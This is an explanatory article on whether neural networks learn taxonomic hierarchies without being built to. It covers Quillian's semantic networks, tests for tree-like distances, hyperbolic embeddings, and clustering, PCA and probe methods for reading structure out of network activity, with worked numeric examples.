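# Whether neural networks learn hierarchical structure without being built to do so

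## Two ways to store what is known about things

Much of what people know about things can be arranged as a tree. A canary is a bird, a bird is an animal, and an animal is a living thing. Each broader category includes more things, which have fewer facts in common. Psychologists and computer scientists call a tree of categories joined by "is a" links a taxonomy. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, usually starts with no taxonomy built in. Yet networks trained on facts about things, or only on text, often learn to arrange those things in a tree-like order, with animals separate from plants and birds separate from fish. Researchers have studied how this order arises and how to interpret it since the 1980s.

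The subject grew out of the study of how human memory is organised. Asked whether a canary can move, most people say yes at once, though few ever learned it as a fact about canaries. A memory could store a tree of categories and look the answer up in it, or it could store no tree and compute the answer from a large set of numbers.

### Looking the answer up in a tree

M. Ross Quillian, a researcher at the American firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, developed the tree version in the 1960s as both a computer program and a theory of human memory. *The Teachable Language Comprehender* (Quillian, 1969) describes a program meant to understand English text by relating it to a large store of facts. The store has one unit for each concept. Every unit begins with a pointer to a more general concept, called its "superset". For example, JOE-SMITH points to MAN, MAN to PERSON, and PERSON to ANIMAL. The unit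 then lists the properties that set the concept apart, so a client is a person with the added property of employing a professional.

The diagram that most psychology textbooks still print applies this scheme to living things. "Can sing" and "is yellow" are stored at the canary node, "can fly" and "has wings" at the bird node, "can move" and "has skin" at the animal node, and "can grow" at the living thing node at the top. To find out whether a canary can move, a procedure starts at the canary node and looks for "can move". If the property isn't there, the procedure follows the "is a" link up to the next node and looks again. In this case it goes through bird and finds "can move" at animal.

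A tree needs to store each fact only once, at the highest node it applies to. In a small tree with eight kinds of plant and animal at the bottom, "can grow" takes one entry instead of eight, and the saving increases with every species added. The tree also allows property inheritance, meaning that what is true of a category is true of its members unless there is a known exception. A new entry for mahi-mahi below fish immediately inherits gills and swimming, and any new fact at the fish node applies to every fish below.

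Bell and Quillian (1969) pointed out in *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net* that much of the information in such a memory is implicit, meaning that a program has to derive it. For example, "a canary can move" is implicit because no entry contains it. The hierarchy itself, however, is explicit, because its nodes and links are separate items that a procedure can inspect, follow and change.

Quillian's original model was less strictly hierarchical than the textbook tree. In his doctoral work, *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) called the single fixed hierarchies of some earlier programs "uncomfortably rigid". His own model had "no predetermined hierarchy of superclasses and subclasses", and any word could be the top of its own hierarchy when a search started from it. The strict tree of living things is a special case, but it is the one that researchers later tested and tried to match with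 neural networks.

### Where the tree ran into trouble

If people search the tree one link at a time, they should take longer to confirm a fact stored two links above the canary node than one stored at that node. Quillian and his colleague Allan Collins tested this in 1969 by timing how long people took to judge whether sentences were true. People took longer over general properties, such as having skin, than over specific ones, such as being able to sing, which was consistent with the tree.

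The result didn't hold up well. *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) describes later experiments in which the times also depended on how typical a property is, how frequent it is, and how closely it goes together with other properties. When experimenters control for those factors, the advantage of specific facts can disappear. Some timings even contradict the order the tree predicts. People confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than that it is a bird, although on the tree the path from chicken to animal runs through bird.

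People are slower to confirm that a chicken is a bird than that a robin is, probably because a chicken is a poor example of a bird and a robin is a good one. A plain "is a" link can't record this difference, because the link is either present or absent.

Familiar categories are difficult to test with, though, because someone may have memorised "whales are mammals" and have no need to infer it. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic avoided this problem by teaching people new material in four experiments. In one, the hierarchy lay only in the features of coloured shapes, and people then judged sentences such as "All pink things are empty". In another they learned nested categories of artificial bugs, and in a third a tree of unfamiliar categories. None of these experiments produced the response times that the tree predicts. In the last experiment, people learned the hierarchy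 only as pairs of category names, and this time their answers slowed with distance, as Collins and Quillian had proposed. The experimenters concluded that people can store a hierarchy and draw inferences along it, but find this difficult and avoid it where they can.

That is fairly strong evidence about human habits, but it doesn't count against using a tree to store facts in a machine. It also doesn't show that people never follow the links up the tree. In an example from Murphy and colleagues, someone whose friend has just bought a muffelet, a new kind of dog, will expect it to have four legs and probably to bark, knowing only that it is a dog.

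Exceptions cause a different kind of difficulty. Most plants have leaves, so it is economical to store "has leaves" at the plant node, but pines have needles. The usual fix is to store the exception at a lower node and let it override the general fact, as with penguins, which are birds that don't fly. Programmers call this a default hierarchy and use it widely. It handles isolated exceptions well enough, but many regularities don't form a hierarchy, so any set of nodes leaves some of them out. Rogers and McClelland point out that robins and sparrows share properties that birds in general lack, so one might add a songbird node. But songbirds also share properties with ravens that they don't share with gulls, and large flightless birds have tendencies of their own, such as building fewer nests.

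The most important gap here is that the theory does not explain where the tree comes from. In the 1966 model, a trained adult, the "coder", built the memory mostly by hand, and Quillian wrote that this "simply finessed" the problem of how people acquire concepts. The plan for the 1969 program was that a human teacher at a teletype would supply facts as the program worked through some twenty children's books about firemen. When Quillian described this plan, he had made no serious attempt to carry it out. More than thirty years later, Rogers and McClelland complained that models in this tradition still had not explained how people acquire the nodes and links.

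### Computing the answer from weights

Quillian's memory is also a network, so it is easily confused with a neural network. In Quillian's network, nodes stand for concepts and links have meanings such as "is a". In a neural network, each node, or unit, has only a number, its activation, and each connection between two units has only a number, its weight.

The units come in layers. A small network for facts about living things might have an input layer with one unit per item (canary, salmon, oak and so on) and an output layer with one unit per property (can move, can fly, has skin). Between the two lies at least one hidden layer, so called because neither the question nor the correct answer fixes what its units should do. Each unit multiplies every activation that reaches it by the weight on that connection, adds up the results together with a constant of its own, and passes the total n through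 an S-shaped curve:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−n))

A large negative total gives an activation near 0, a total of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive total gives an activation near 1.

To ask about the canary, one sets the canary's input unit to 1 and all the others to 0. This is a one-hot input. One-hot inputs don't encode which things are similar. Every pair is the same distance apart, so pine starts out no closer to oak than to salmon.

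This example uses invented numbers to show the rest of the computation. Suppose the hidden layer has two units, and the weights from the input layer produce the activations in the second and third columns below. The "can move" unit has weights of 8 and 0 from the two hidden units and a constant of −4. The "can fly" unit has weights of 4 and 8 and a constant of −8.

| Item | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | "Can move" | "Can fly" |
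|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Salmon | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Oak | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

For the canary, the "can move" total is 8 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.8 − 4 = 3.2, and the curve turns 3.2 into 0.96. So yes, a canary can move. The answer arrives in one pass, with no search and no stop at "bird" or "animal" on the way. A general fact takes no longer than a specific one, which, as Rogers and McClelland observe, spares this kind of model the wrong prediction about response times. (Avoiding a wrong prediction is a modest achievement. It doesn't show that brains work this way.)

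The canary's two hidden activations, 0.9 and 0.8, form its representation, which is the pattern of activity the network produces internally for that item, written as a list of numbers. These numbers are also the coordinates of a point. Points for two hidden units can be plotted on paper, and the formula for distance has the same form with eight or eight thousand units, though the space can't be drawn. In the table, the canary lies 0.70 from the salmon and 0.85 from the oak. A smaller distance means greater similarity, and similar items get similar outputs because every item's pattern passes through the same output weights. In a rough counterpart of inheritance, a sparrow placed near the canary, at 0.85 and 0.75, gets 0.94 for "can move" and 0.80 for "can fly", even though the network has no facts about sparrows.

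Real networks use distributed representations, in which each item is spread over many units and each unit takes part in representing many items. One advantage is capacity. If each of N units is either on or off, using one unit per item can distinguish N items, while using patterns across the units can distinguish 2^N. For eight units, that is 256 items instead of 8. The more important advantage is generalisation, as in the sparrow example. However, distributed representations are harder to interpret. The first hidden unit in the table can be read as "animal" only because someone chose the numbers to make it so. Rogers and McClelland stress that single units in the trained networks they study cannot be read this directly.

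Nothing so far explains why the canary's point should lie near the sparrow's. In 1981 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton built a network of this general kind in which two elephants, Clyde and Elmer, could have similar patterns, so that a network that stored the fact that Clyde is grey would also produce "grey" for Elmer. But Hinton chose the patterns by hand so, as with Quillian's coder, a person still had to decide what resembles what.

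Training removes the person from that step. The weights start as small random numbers, which gives all the items nearly the same pattern. The experimenter presents an item, lets activation run forward, and compares each output with its target, 1 if the item has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared differences is the error. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The change to a weight is

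Δw = ε × δ × a

where a is the activation of the unit that sends the signal, ε is a small constant that sets the step size, and δ measures how much a change in the receiving unit's total would reduce the error. For an output unit with activation y and target t, δ is (t − y) × y × (1 − y). For a hidden unit with activation h, one multiplies the δ of each output unit by the weight that leads to it, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by h × (1 − h). This backward pass, called backpropagation, carries the correction from the outputs to the earliest weights. The steps have to be small, and training repeats the whole set of examples many times.

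With one-hot inputs, every other input unit has an activation of 0 while the canary's unit is on, so the formula doesn't change their weights. Each item therefore has its own weights into the hidden layer, and these determine its position in the representation space. All items share the weights from the hidden layer onwards. If the canary and the robin end up close together, it is because learning the facts about each moved them there through the shared weights.

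### What would play the part of "bird"

No unit or link in this network is labeled "bird". Some networks, including the one David Rumelhart built around 1990 to learn facts about living things, do have an output unit for the word. Such a unit is another answer the network can produce, like "can fly". The facts about birds are not attached to it, and the route from canary to "can move" does not pass through it.

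In Quillian's tree, the bird node groups canaries and robins together and separates them from salmon. It also stores what they have in common, so that those properties apply to any new bird added to the tree. Training a neural network only adjusts weights to reduce error on particular facts. Does it create anything that plays the same role as the bird node? People who disagree about this are often answering different questions, so it helps to consider each one separately.

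If the network contains a hierarchy, it is implicit in the similarities among the network's representations or in the weights that produce them. Testing for it requires defining what arrangement of points would count as a tree, then measuring whether the representations, treated as points, have that arrangement. Almost any collection of points will look somewhat clumped, so a plot with the birds on one side is weak evidence of a hierarchy.

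Training might have produced the hierarchy from facts that never mention one. Or a person might have supplied it, either openly, as Hinton did with the elephants, or less visibly, through the choice of facts and the design of the network. Before any training, the facts may already contain some of the hierarchy, because what is true of canaries overlaps more with what is true of robins than with what is true of oaks.

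A network that represents a sparrow much as it represents a canary can correctly answer questions about whether the sparrow flies. It is less clear that a network could learn a new fact about birds once and apply it to every bird it represents. Quillian's tree can do this with a single entry at the bird node.

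## What counts as a hierarchy, and what counts as built in

Whether a network learned a hierarchy on its own depends on how we define "hierarchy" and "outside help." A table of four living things and seven properties is enough to work out both definitions.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
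| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest measure of distance between two items is the number of properties on which they differ. The canary and the salmon differ on two (flying and swimming), as do the oak and the rose (bark and petals). Any animal differs from any plant on four. For example, the canary and the oak differ on moving, roots, flying and bark. So the distance is 2 within a kingdom and 4 across kingdoms, although the table has no column for "animal" or "plant".

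### Testing distances for a tree

A set of distances is ultrametric if, for any three items x, y and z,

d(x, z) ≤ max{d(x, y), d(y, z)}

This is stricter than the ordinary triangle inequality, which has the sum of the two distances on the right instead of the larger one. It amounts to a three-point test: in every triangle of items, the two longest sides must be equal. The four items form four triangles. Each has two corners in one kingdom and one in the other, so its sides are 2, 4 and 4, and it passes. (Straight-line distances between the rows are the square roots of these counts, 1.41 and 2, and they pass too.)

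A tree fits the distances exactly if they pass the test. Two items go in the same group if the distance between them is no more than a chosen cut-off. With ordinary distances, these groups can be inconsistent, because x may be close enough to y, and y to z, while x is too far from z. The ultrametric inequality rules this out, so every cut-off gives groups that don't overlap, and raising the cut-off can only merge them. In the table, a cut-off of 1 leaves four separate items, a cut-off of 2 gives the animals and the plants, and a cut-off of 4 gives one group of living things.

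The three-point test is too strict for trees with branches of different lengths. Suppose the table also had columns for gills and scales, which only the salmon has. The salmon would then be 4 from the canary and 6 from each plant, while the canary would still be 4 from each plant. The triangle of canary, salmon and oak would have sides of 4, 4 and 6 and fail the test, even though a tree with a longer branch to the salmon fits the distances exactly. A four-point test handles such cases by splitting four items into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, adding the distances within the pairs for each split, and checking that the two largest sums are equal. Here the sums are 6, 10 and 10, so the items pass. Half the gap between the two largest sums measures how far four points are from fitting a tree.

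In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to ten language models, dividing it by the largest distance in each set. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the median was about 0.995 in the middle layers, which is very far from tree-like, and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the final layer. These numbers are hard to interpret because the triangle inequality caps the published formula at 0.5, so the values must come from some other calculation. Also, the points were the words and word fragments of a prompt, such as a maths problem, so even a perfect score would not show that a model places canaries under birds in a hierarchy.

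The three-point test can also mislead in spaces with many dimensions, such as those of network representations. Murtagh (2008), in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, scattered 100 points at random and counted how many triangles passed the test, to within a small tolerance. In 20 dimensions 13% passed, and in 20,000 dimensions 94% did. Random points in a very large space are all about equally far apart, so nearly every triangle is close to equilateral. A tree of such points contains no categories, because everything branches from a single point, though Murtagh concludes that very high-dimensional data are inherently hierarchical. Triangles with one short side, like the 2, 4, 4 triangles in the table, are better evidence of hierarchy. When Murtagh used two real clusters of 100 points each in 20,000 dimensions, 74% of triangles had this shape, which is about the share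 with corners in both clusters.

### Clusters, rings and grids

Four items are too few to distinguish a hierarchy from two flat clusters, since a single division is the smallest possible tree. Nested categories need at least one more level. Suppose we add a robin at distance 1 from the canary, 2 from the salmon and 4 from both plants. The birds would then form a group within the animals, and the distances would still be ultrametric.

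Other arrangements fail one or both tests. On a colour wheel of red, yellow, green and blue, neighbouring colours are 1 apart and opposite colours are 2 apart. The distances among red, yellow and green are 1, 1 and 2, which fail the three-point test. The four colours together fail the four-point test, with sums of 2, 2 and 4. A simple ordering, such as judges ranked from liberal to conservative, is harder to classify. It fails the three-point test but passes the four-point test, because a line is a tree that never branches.

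Living things also have properties that cut across the taxonomy. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, give male and female as an example. If we split the canary and the salmon by sex and add a column for "is female", a male canary is at distance 1 from a female canary, 2 from a male salmon and 3 from a female salmon. These four animals fail both tests. They form a grid, with species along one side and sex along the other. A tree could divide each species into males and females, but the females would then have no node of their own, so a fact about females in general would need an entry under every species.

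Real data usually mix these forms. A network that accurately represents a grid of species and sex could do worse on a test for trees than a network that ignores sex.

### Similarity, direction and usable links

"The network has learned a taxonomy" can mean three things, each requiring more than the one before. The weakest is nested similarity, which the tests above measure. It means only that the representations form groups within groups.

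A stronger claim is that the network represents the direction from member to category. A canary is a bird, but a bird is not necessarily a canary. Distance can't express this because it is the same in both directions. *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (2015) makes this objection to the usual similarity measures and proposes learning a map that preserves order instead of distance. If the table had a row for "animal" with a 1 under only "grows" and "moves", the distance between that row and the canary's would be one property in either direction. But the canary's row would have every property in the animal's row, plus one more. This second comparison has a direction, and a network that represents "is a" needs something equivalent in its vectors.

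A test for direction should include true pairs in reverse order. If the false examples are mostly unrelated pairs, such as canary and oak, a model can score well using similarity alone. In *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings* (2018), a symmetric measure did only slightly worse than an asymmetric one at predicting whether one word is a more general term for another, even though a symmetric measure cannot capture direction. *Hierarchical Embeddings for Hypernymy Detection and Directionality* (2017) raises a similar doubt about classifiers trained on ordinary word vectors.

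The strongest claim is that the network has links that a procedure can follow, use for inheritance and change one at a time, like those in Quillian's tree. A network might rank every pair of words correctly by generality without having such links.

The dolphin shows why the distinction matters. It grows, moves and swims, so its row in the table would be identical to the salmon's, and nested similarity on these properties would class it as a fish. Adding properties such as lungs and warm blood would help, but wouldn't settle the matter. In *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) analysed 33 animals with 102 features, using a model that links similar items without requiring a tree. It connected the aquatic mammals to the fish and the penguin as well as to the other mammals. These links reasonably summarise the dolphin's similarities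 to other animals, but they don't establish whether it is a fish or a mammal.

A network would have to place the dolphin under "mammal" and not under "fish" to represent direction correctly, however close the dolphin lies to the salmon. If the links are usable, someone who hears that a dolphin is a mammal and not a fish can reclassify it at once and expect it to produce milk. According to Lake and colleagues, critics of purely implicit structure object that such a statement is hard to add to a network that has learned only from patterns of properties.

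### Other things that people call trees

These definitions are for taxonomies, but researchers also look for other kinds of hierarchy in networks. A wing is part of a canary but not a kind of canary. It doesn't resemble a canary or inherit its properties, such as the ability to sing, so nested similarity would be the wrong test for a part-whole hierarchy.

In a family tree, the links join individual people. Everyone has two parents, so branches merge as well as divide. The links also combine differently, since a parent of a parent is a grandparent, whereas a kind of bird is also a kind of animal.

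Sentences also have trees. In "the canary that the cats chased sings", the subject of "sings" is "canary", although "cats" is closer to the verb. The grammatical tree shows this grouping, but only for that sentence. A network can store the fact that canaries are birds in its weights during training, but it has to work out the structure of each new sentence as it reads. A network's success with one kind of hierarchy is therefore only weak evidence that it can learn another.

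### Where the hierarchy could come from

If a trained network's representations pass the tests, whether the tree counts as built in or learned depends on where it came from. A tree that the architecture forces on the network is completely built in. One that comes from the training objective or the labels is partly built in, because a person supplied it and the network had to learn it. A tree that comes only from the statistics of the data counts as learned. A tree that comes from the analyst's method may not be in the network at all.

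In *v-PuNNs*, N'guessan (2025) describes an architecture that always arranges items in a tree. Each item has a code with one digit for each level, so the four living things could be 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the first digit separating animals from plants. The distance between two items depends only on how many leading digits their codes share, and each weight belongs to one branch of the tree. N'guessan found no violations of the ultrametric inequality, but distances defined this way always satisfy it.

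The same system has the tree in its objective, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Unlike the squared error described earlier, this error includes a penalty for every level at which the predicted code differs from the correct one, so mistaking a canary for an oak adds a larger penalty than mistaking it for a salmon. An ordinary network trained on this objective would probably learn a hierarchy even though its architecture allows any arrangement.

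A more familiar way to build in a hierarchy is through labels. *Learning Representations For Images With Hierarchical Labels* (2020) deals with pictures whose labels form a hierarchy, so a person has already decided which pictures belong together at each level. A network with output units for "bird" and "animal", like Rumelhart's, receives some help of this kind. One can check how much it matters by removing those units and training the network again.

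The statistics of the data can be hierarchical even if nobody labels the categories. The rows of the four-item table, for example, are ultrametric before any training begins. Saxe and colleagues generated larger data sets on the same principle. Each property started at the top of a tree and passed down to the items at the bottom, with a small chance of changing along each branch, so items with a recent common ancestor shared most of their properties. With enough properties, the similarities among items become ultrametric. When a ring generates the data instead, the similarities follow a different pattern, and in their analysis the same network learns that pattern too, so nothing in the network favours trees in particular.

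Even so, someone chose the properties, and a person with the taxonomy in mind will tend to list roots and wings and may leave out colour, size and whether the thing lives in a garden. A hierarchy learned from such a list is less impressive than one learned from ordinary text, which is not written to teach biology.

The analyst can also introduce a tree after training. Lake and colleagues point out that many standard algorithms find only a form chosen in advance. Hierarchical clustering, for example, turns any set of distances into a tree, even the distances between colours on a colour wheel. Lake and colleagues also describe the network that Rogers and McClelland studied as "not constrained or biased to learn a tree". That description is fair for the network's architecture and objective, but the labels and the choice of facts need separate checks.

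### Embeddings designed for trees

Some researchers deliberately build the tree in. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, gave each of the 82,115 nouns in WordNet a point in hyperbolic space. WordNet is a database of English that records, among other things, which nouns name kinds of which others. They trained on 743,241 of its "is a" pairs, including indirect ones such as canary and animal. Training moved the two nouns in each pair closer together than randomly chosen nouns without that relation.

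Hyperbolic space suits trees because it has enough room for them. If every node has two children, there are 1,024 nodes ten levels down. Suppose the nodes at each level sit on a circle around the root, with a radius equal to the level. On flat paper, the tenth circle has a circumference of about 63, which leaves 0.06 units of length per node. In the hyperbolic plane, the circumference is 2π sinh(r), which grows exponentially. At a radius of 10 it is about 69,000, or 68 units per node.

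Hyperbolic distances also behave like paths through a tree. The Poincaré disk is a map of the hyperbolic plane inside a circle of radius 1, with distances given by

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the centre on the map. Put a parent at the centre and two children at right angles to each other. On flat paper, the direct route between the children is always 71% as long as the route through the parent. On the disk, it is 76% as long when the children are halfway to the edge and 93% when they are 0.99 of the way. As De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, explain, the figure approaches 100% at the edge, just as the only path between siblings in a tree runs through their parent.

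*Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding* (2020) notes that hyperbolic space looks flat at small scales and tree-like only at large ones. A tree therefore has to be spread out to embed well, but this crowds its points against the edge of the disk, where tiny differences in position matter. De Sa and colleagues needed almost 500 bits per coordinate to embed WordNet in two dimensions, though 32 bits were enough in ten dimensions.

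The hyperbolic plane can represent the distances in any tree as accurately as one likes, but flat space can't, however many dimensions it has. *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018) attributes this to the exponential growth in the number of nodes. The limit applies to path lengths among all the nodes, including the internal ones, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks, whose vectors lie in flat space, are badly suited to hierarchies. Ultrametric distances among the items at the bottom always fit in flat space exactly, given enough dimensions. The four living things need only three dimensions, with the canary and the salmon at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and the oak and the rose at (0, 1, √14) and (0, −1, √14).

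Flat space also does better in practice than Nickel and Kiela's results suggested. They scored embeddings out of 100 on how reliably each noun's more general terms lay closer to it than unrelated nouns did. With 200 dimensions, they reported 87 for hyperbolic space and 16.8 for flat space. Bansal and Benton reran the experiment in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (2021) and got 89.3 for hyperbolic space and 92.2 for flat space. They suspect that the original experiment confined the flat embeddings to a ball of radius 1, because adding that limit reproduced the low scores. Hyperbolic space still scores much higher with 20 dimensions, at 89.1 against 11.2, but the scores are level by 50. Language models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they have no obvious need for curved space.

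The choice of space still favours one kind of structure. *Browser-based Hyperbolic Visualization of Graphs* (2022) reports that trees fit best in hyperbolic space, while grids, chains and rings fit best in flat space. Nickel and Kiela describe their choice of hyperbolic space as a bias, and they also train on pairs taken from a taxonomy. Their method receives no information about which noun in a pair is more general, but this partly emerges anyway. "Animal" has to be close to thousands of other nouns, so it fits best near the centre. Distance from the centre therefore indicates how specific a noun is, although the distance between two nouns is symmetric.

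Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, supplied the direction as well. They gave each noun a position in two dimensions of space and one of time, borrowing the geometry of special relativity. Because a canary is a bird, "canary" must come later than "bird", by at least the distance between them in space. The algorithm starts with random positions in space and all times at zero, then moves category members later until every pair satisfies this rule. To find a noun's parent, it takes all the points from which a signal could have reached the noun at or below the speed of light, and picks the one separated from it by the smallest spacetime interval.

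The researchers call the result a perfect embedding of 82,115 nouns. WordNet isn't strictly a tree, because 2,213 of its nouns have more than one parent, so they first kept a single line of ancestors for each noun. The algorithm then typically got about 90% of these lines right, and a repair step compared the rest with WordNet and moved the misplaced nouns. This shows that three dimensions can store a large taxonomy, but it doesn't show that the algorithm can discover one.

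It comes close to having usable links, because you can climb from "canary" to the top by repeatedly searching for a parent. Changing a link is harder. In Quillian's tree, moving a noun to a new parent means changing one pointer, but here, repairing one noun's line of ancestors can disrupt another's, so Anabalón and colleagues rechecked all of them on every pass. Embedding the nouns took about 30 minutes, and checking and repairing them took most of the remaining seven and a half hours.

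## How a hierarchy is read out of a network's activity

To look for a hierarchy in a trained network, a researcher presents the items one at a time and records the activation of every unit in some layer. This produces a table with a row for each item and a column for each unit. A person can more or less read the table when the layer has eight units, but a layer in a language model has thousands. Researchers therefore summarise the rows with a few standard methods, all of which can mislead.

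The four living things are a useful test case because we already know that their distances form a tree. We can treat their rows of properties as rows of activity. The straight-line distance between two rows is 1.41 within a kingdom and 2 across kingdoms.

### Clustering

Agglomerative clustering builds a tree from the bottom up. It starts with each item in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and records the distance between them as the height of the merge. Then it computes the distance from the new group to every other group and repeats until only one group is left. Here the canary and the salmon merge at 1.41, as do the oak and the rose, and the two pairs merge at 2.

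The result depends on how one measures the distance between groups. Average linkage takes the mean of all the distances between a member of one group and a member of the other. Single linkage uses only the closest two members, and complete linkage only the furthest two. Another version, used for the best-known cluster diagrams of Rumelhart's network, replaces each merged pair with the point halfway between them. On the four living things, it puts the last join at 1.73 instead of 2. All these rules assume that the items fall into groups within groups, so they produce a hierarchy even when the items don't have one.

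### Principal components and scaling

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the rows vary most. It first subtracts the average row from every row, so that the data are centred on zero. The first component is the direction with the most variance, the second is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on.

A convenient way to compute the components starts from the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between every pair of rows. (To get an inner product, multiply the matching entries of two rows and add up the results.) After centring, the Gram matrix of the four living things is:

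| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Salmon | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Oak | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Rose | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

If each animal has the value 1 and each plant −1, multiplying the matrix by this pattern gives 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3 for the canary, 3 for the salmon and −3 for each plant. The result is three times the original pattern, so the pattern is a component with strength 3. The pattern that separates only the canary from the salmon (1, −1, 0, 0) has strength 1, as does the one that separates the oak from the rose. The strengths add up to 5, so the animal–plant component accounts for 60% of the variance and the two finer splits for 20% each. Moving and having roots contribute most to the first component, with opposite signs. Growing contributes nothing because all four items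 grow.

Multidimensional scaling needs only the distances, so it also works on data such as people's ratings of how alike two things are. Its classical form squares the distances, subtracts the average of each row and each column, adds back the overall average, and multiplies by −½. This turns the squared distances of 0, 2 and 4 into 1.25, 0.25 and −0.75, the entries of the Gram matrix above, so scaling and PCA place the items identically. The division between broad and fine components also appears more generally. Cuadras and Oller show in *Eigenanalysis and metric multidimensional scaling on hierarchical structures* that ultrametric distances produce some coordinates that describe the clusters and others that describe the objects inside each cluster.

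### Similarity matrices and probes

Two layers with different numbers of units have no coordinates in common, but researchers can still compare the distances between items in each layer. In the usual method, representational similarity analysis, they list the distance between every pair of items in each layer and correlate the two lists. They can also replace the second list with distances from an ideal tree, which are 1 for pairs in the same kingdom and 2 for pairs in different kingdoms. For the four living things, the correlation with this tree is 1.

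A probe is a simple model trained to predict a given property from the representations, so training it requires labels. A linear probe for "animal" multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the item as an animal if the total is positive. Suppose we train one on only the salmon and the oak, and use the difference between their rows as the weights. The salmon then scores 2 and the oak −2. The canary and the rose, which were not used in training, score 1 and −1. Both are classified correctly because the canary shares movement and a lack of roots with the salmon. Without the columns for movement and roots, the canary and the rose would both score 0 and the probe couldn't classify them.

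Probes can predict distances as well as categories. The structural probe, for example, uses distances to look for a sentence's grammatical tree. With any probe, the researcher has to name the property in advance and assume that a simple formula can extract it from the network's activity.

### A tree from four points on a square

The main objection to cluster diagrams is that the algorithm returns a tree whatever the data, as it does for the colour wheel. The corners of a square also form a ring. If neighbouring corners are 1 apart, opposite corners are 1.41 apart. Average linkage starts by merging one of the four equally close pairs. If it merges the top two corners, it merges the bottom two next, also at 1. It then joins the two pairs at 1.21, the average length of the two sides and two diagonals between them. The resulting diagram shows two pairs inside a larger group, much like the diagram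 for the animals and plants.

If the algorithm had taken the left-hand corners first, the diagram would have paired left with left and right with right. *mdendro* (2023), which describes a software package for clustering, points out that the order of the rows in the data file can determine which pairing appears. The linkage rule also affects the diagram. Single linkage puts the final join at 1, so that all the corners join at the same height, and complete linkage puts it at 1.41.

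One check is to compare the distances in the tree with the true distances. The distance between two items in the tree is the height at which they first join.

| Pair of corners | True distance | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| Top side | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom side | 1 | 1 |
| Left side | 1 | 1.21 |
| Right side | 1 | 1.21 |
| First diagonal | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| Second diagonal | 1.41 | 1.21 |

The tree-fit correlation, which statisticians call the cophenetic correlation, is the ordinary correlation between the two columns:

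r = Σ(d − d̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²)

where d is a true distance, t is the matching tree distance, and d̄ and t̄ are their averages, both 1.14 here. The top of the fraction is 0.057 and the bottom is 0.114, so r is 0.5. For the four living things, the tree distances equal the true ones and r is 1.

This score has no set threshold for concluding that a hierarchy is present. Four evenly spaced points on a line contain no groups, yet they score 0.63 if the algorithm first merges the pair at each end. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) adds that the score can change with the distance measure and the clustering algorithm. Some analysts use the score to choose the algorithm, as in *A Data Mining Approach for Detecting Collusion in Unproctored Online Exams* (2023), which compared three linkage rules and kept average linkage. This is a sensible way to find the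 most faithful tree, but an analyst who picks the best of three scores should do the same for any baseline.

A better test is to fit other shapes to the same data. A flat plane fits the square exactly, while the four living things need three dimensions. Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982), in *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, generated artificial data from planes and from trees, added noise, and fitted both shapes to each set. The shape that had generated the data fitted better at every level of noise. They also found two quick ways to tell which shape suits the data. The first is the skew of the distances. Four of the six distances among the living things are long, compared with two of the six on the square. The second is the proportion of elongated triangles, which have two long sides and a short one. All four triangles of living things are elongated, and none of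 the square's are. In most of the roughly twenty sets of real data they examined, either a tree or a plane fitted clearly better than the other.

More complicated structures fit better because they have more parts to adjust, so a fair comparison has to penalize the extra parts. Lake and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from a structure's score for every link. They also tested the method on artificial data whose structure they knew. It recovered a tree and a ring in all ten runs, but never exactly recovered a chain, because grouping the objects at the ends reduced the number of links. Any method for finding hierarchies would benefit from a similar test before it is used on a network.

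### Pictures and rotated components

Papers often present PCA as a two-dimensional plot. For the four living things, the first two components hold 80% of the variance. But if the second component separates the canary from the salmon, the plot puts the oak and the rose on the same spot, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network can't tell plants apart. Authors can avoid this by stating how much variance the plot omits and running any test for a tree on the full distances.

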